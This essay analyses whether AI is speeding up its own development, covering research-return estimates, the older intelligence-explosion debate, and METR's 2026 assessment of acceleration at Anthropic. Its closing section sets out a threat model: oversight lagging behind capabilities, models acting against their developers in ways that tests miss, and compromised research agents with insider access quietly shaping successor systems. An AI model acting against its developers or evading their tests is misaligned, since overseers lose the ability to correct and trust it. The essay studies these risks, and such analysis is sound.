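AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which also use chips. Suppose labour and experimental computing contribute equally, so that research input is the square root of their product. If the number of chips stays the same, doubling the labour multiplies research input by only 1.41. An r of 1.2 then has the effect of an r of 0.6, and each doubling takes 32% longer than the one before. Progress would speed up only if r were above 2.

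This result depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If good researchers can predict most results and run only the few tests that matter, a fixed supply of chips holds them back less. If every idea needs its own experiment, extra researchers achieve nothing once all the chips are in use. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour and computing replaced each other easily, but in the other, which accounted for experiments near the frontier getting larger, they hardly did so at all.

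Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. This helps with ideas that can be tested in small models, but many of the most important improvements seem to work only at large scale. In an extreme case, capability might equal the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A measures the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 would not increase it without more chips.

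A company whose models improve can earn more money and spend it on data centres to improve them further. This already happens, but building data centres takes much longer than copying software.

### Estimates of the returns

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. A year later, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central estimate of 1.2.

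Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress is already feeding itself strongly enough to keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. They did not assume that AI does all the research. Their condition is

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software > 1,

where each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. For the returns to research they used 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r = 1, research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points to keep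 the pace steady, which comes to about 15% per point.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers had no clear productivity gain from AI around the first model's release, but around the second's they estimated that it had made them four times as productive. Even if their estimate was right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

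This is only slightly reassuring, because the answer depends on the estimate of r. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of the whole software stack grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, which the fourfold gain exceeds. Another estimate, for small models, implies an r below 0.4. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose". They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they are least certain about how much a more capable model adds to research. The paper argues that this contribution is growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

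### The older argument about explosions

Good assumed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Later writers disagreed mainly about whether each improvement would make the next one easier, though few described their disagreement that way.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, asked how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. Part of his evidence was human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans can do vastly more, and natural selection kept favouring larger brains for millions of years. This would be hard to explain if the returns on larger brains had been falling steeply. He also thought the history of science was a poor guide, because the brains doing the research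 stayed the same throughout. If chip designers had run on the chips they designed, every new generation would have made them think faster.

The figures for chips support him on that last point. Each doubling took about 15% more work, so designers who thought twice as fast would have finished their work on the next one in a little over half the time, though they would still have had to wait for the factories. His evidence from evolution is weaker. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and a small gain in intelligence might greatly help a species whose members live by talking and copying one another. That wouldn't mean a better brain makes it easier to design an even better one.

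The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, thinks a capable mind is a large collection of tools and pieces of knowledge, so there is no single thing called intelligence for a machine to improve. He also thinks most innovation comes from many small advances by many people. He concludes that one system working alone should not be able to outpace the rest of the world, which is also innovating and trading the results.

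Hanson has been right about the small advances so far. But Anthropic starts from the same observation and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is the kind of work coding agents do best. Hanson's argument is a good reason to expect no single decisive invention, and perhaps no runaway program in a basement. It is a less convincing reason to expect slow progress from a company that runs thousands of agents, each making small advances that the others can use the same day.

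François Chollet, who later designed the ARC tests, raised a different objection in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence always develops in a particular body and environment. A child who grew up without human contact would not invent science, and most of what makes people capable is outside their heads, in books, tools and other people. Those surroundings would soon limit the gains from improving the brain alone. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet needs ever more people and money to keep making discoveries at about the same rate.

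A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn algebra, so the brain clearly matters as well as the environment. Chollet also describes science as a system in which better knowledge adds few scientists. If better software does increase the number of researchers, progress could speed up despite the same diminishing returns. Chollet's point about the environment has held up better. Agents that rewrite their own code have made the most progress where people gave them reliable tests, which are part of the environment in his sense.

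### Humanity as a precedent

A related argument is that humans have gathered knowledge for thousands of years without redesigning their own brains, so a machine that has read everything may be no better able to redesign itself.

The comparison leaves out how hard it is to experiment on brains. Nobody can copy a brain, change a billion connections, test the copy for a week and go back to the original if the copy is worse. Developers do something very close to this with neural networks every day. But they mostly change weights by training, because they can't yet read them well enough to write in a new skill by hand. A model that studied its own weights would face much the same difficulty.

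People also became far better at solving problems with the brains they had. A clerk who knows place-value numerals and a rule for carrying can do sums much faster than a Roman could. *From Grind to Grasp* mentions writing, printing and digital networks, which let people build on earlier results instead of working them out again. This is like an agent whose model is frozen while its scaffold steadily improves. The improvement continued for thousands of years without clearly levelling off.

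For most of that time, population growth also sped up. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained this with a loop much like the one in the formula above, in which better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. This history is some evidence that progress speeds up when the number of researchers rises with technology, a connection that AI could restore. Since people had to be there to use the knowledge, it doesn't support the idea that a store of knowledge speeds up progress by itself.

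### Speeding up one part

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, used Google's Gemini models to make Gemini's own training slightly faster. The models propose changes to a program, and AlphaEvolve scores each version automatically and builds on the best. One of its targets was a kernel (a small program that carries out one heavy operation on a chip) used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

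The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had eliminated that time, training would still have taken about 95% as long. If each round saved 1%, it would take about 70 rounds to halve the training time. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said each loop took months.

Suppose a training run has two stages that take equal time, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that stage ten times faster cuts the total time to 55%. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the total to about 50%, so the later and apparently larger gain saves much less time. Some parts are also close to their ceiling. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares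 an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach. The harvest is quick at first, but then somebody has to reach the higher branches or get a taller robot.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic acknowledges that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that real training became 52 times as fast. But because the task stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that the models got much better at this sort of work.

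Models have a weaker record on deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A model that does better than researchers mainly when they are making a mistake is useful for a second opinion but not yet ready to direct research.

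In one experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

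### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

None of these tests measures whether the company as a whole builds better models faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out, with access to staff and to the scores of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

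Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the old rate is set at 1, the current rate is 1.9, and AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told the investigators that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and that it made few fully autonomous contributions.

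The trend is similar for public models. METR also tracks the length of tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled human. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, this length was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

In informal polls at Anthropic, people who used the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is more than the tenfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, but the newest model also scores higher on the index, so the gain is spread over more points. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's earlier surveys for small samples and poor framing, and pointed out that progress could speed up a great deal before AI does the whole job.

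The poll results are interesting mainly because they are so far from 1.9. The gap may exist because other parts of the process, such as waiting for experiments, now limit the overall speed. If half of the work of building a model went 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. But this explanation is a guess, and people may simply overestimate how much AI helps them.

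METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant ones, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the result. Outsiders can't check its reasoning, so they have to rely on its judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster, which is a reasonable concern.

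Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and noted that even the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

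The "if" in Cotra's sentence matters because a laboratory that goes from hardly using AI to using it everywhere will speed up once, whatever the returns to research are. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth can't be repeated many times, because a share can't exceed 100%. The 1.9 figure is therefore good evidence that AI has sped up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speedup will sustain itself. Showing that would require the rate to keep rising after the laboratory had handed over to AI most of the work it could.

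### What an index can miss

The index also measures only some of what people want from a more capable model. Its benchmarks are well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so scores may rise faster than other abilities. Eryk Salvaggio's objection applies here, because progress on automatically checkable problems doesn't show progress in the judgement that research also needs. Anthropic's tests of research decisions suggest that this judgement is improving too, but more slowly and from a lower level.

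Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI could rapidly get better at mathematics, programming and making itself more efficient without improving any faster than before at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 1.3 times the one METR used, the acceleration shrinks from 1.9 to about 1.5. An apparent acceleration could also come partly from the way the index is built, because nobody knows whether a ten-point rise near the top represents as much extra ability as one lower down. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more kinds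 of research than it has so far.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argued in a 2018 essay for the European Parliament that intelligence develops only in response to challenges, so a program that modifies itself without suitable ones won't get smarter. He also argued that testing takes longer and longer as a system becomes more complex, because every new ability has to work with all the old ones. His point about challenges fits nearly everything that self-modifying agents have done, including EURISKO. The need for challenges is less of an obstacle where a computer can generate them endlessly, as in chess or formal proof. He may be right about testing, but if developers don't wait for the slower tests, the slowdown will create a danger instead of limiting progress.

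Better data would help to settle some of this. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting of how much of their research AI companies have automated. Companies also do not regularly publish how much computing goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many of the gains come from AI's ideas. No disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. METR's investigation supplied some of the missing data, but it covered one company on one occasion, and most of the evidence was unavailable.

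### Why speed could defeat oversight

Suppose a developer and its outside testers need three months to find and fix the dangers in a new model. At the old rate, newer models gain three months' worth of progress in the meantime. At 1.9 times that rate, they gain nearly six months' worth, and at ten times, two and a half years' worth. Even with equally careful testing, the safeguards would then suit a model several generations behind the one in use.

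A delay like this has already occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. By the time METR published this on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how much the work was speeding up.

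The argument that this could end in catastrophe doesn't require an endless explosion, or even an r above 1, because one burst of fast progress might be enough. But the argument does depend on several other assumptions.

One premise is that oversight speeds up less than capabilities do. AI can also help with safety research, and the experiment on supervising stronger models is an encouraging example. But AI helps most where a computer can check the answer, and it is very hard to check by computer whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. So capabilities are likely to improve fastest, and understanding of how models behave is likely to lag behind. This seems to me the most plausible of the premises, although a reliable way to check a model's motives would undermine it.

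The fast progress must also reach abilities that can do serious harm. Narrow gains are probably enough for cyberattacks, since software is where AI improves fastest. They may not be enough for a system to act in the wider world against people who want to stop it.

Then somebody has to misuse those abilities, or the models have to act against their developers' intentions in ways that tests miss. Rare flaws could compound as models build their successors, and an attacker might introduce one. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so anyone who compromised an agent could quietly influence later systems.

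Finally, developers have to carry on without waiting for the tests to catch up. They could choose to wait instead. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. But it also points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that carries on in secret while the others wait could take the lead.
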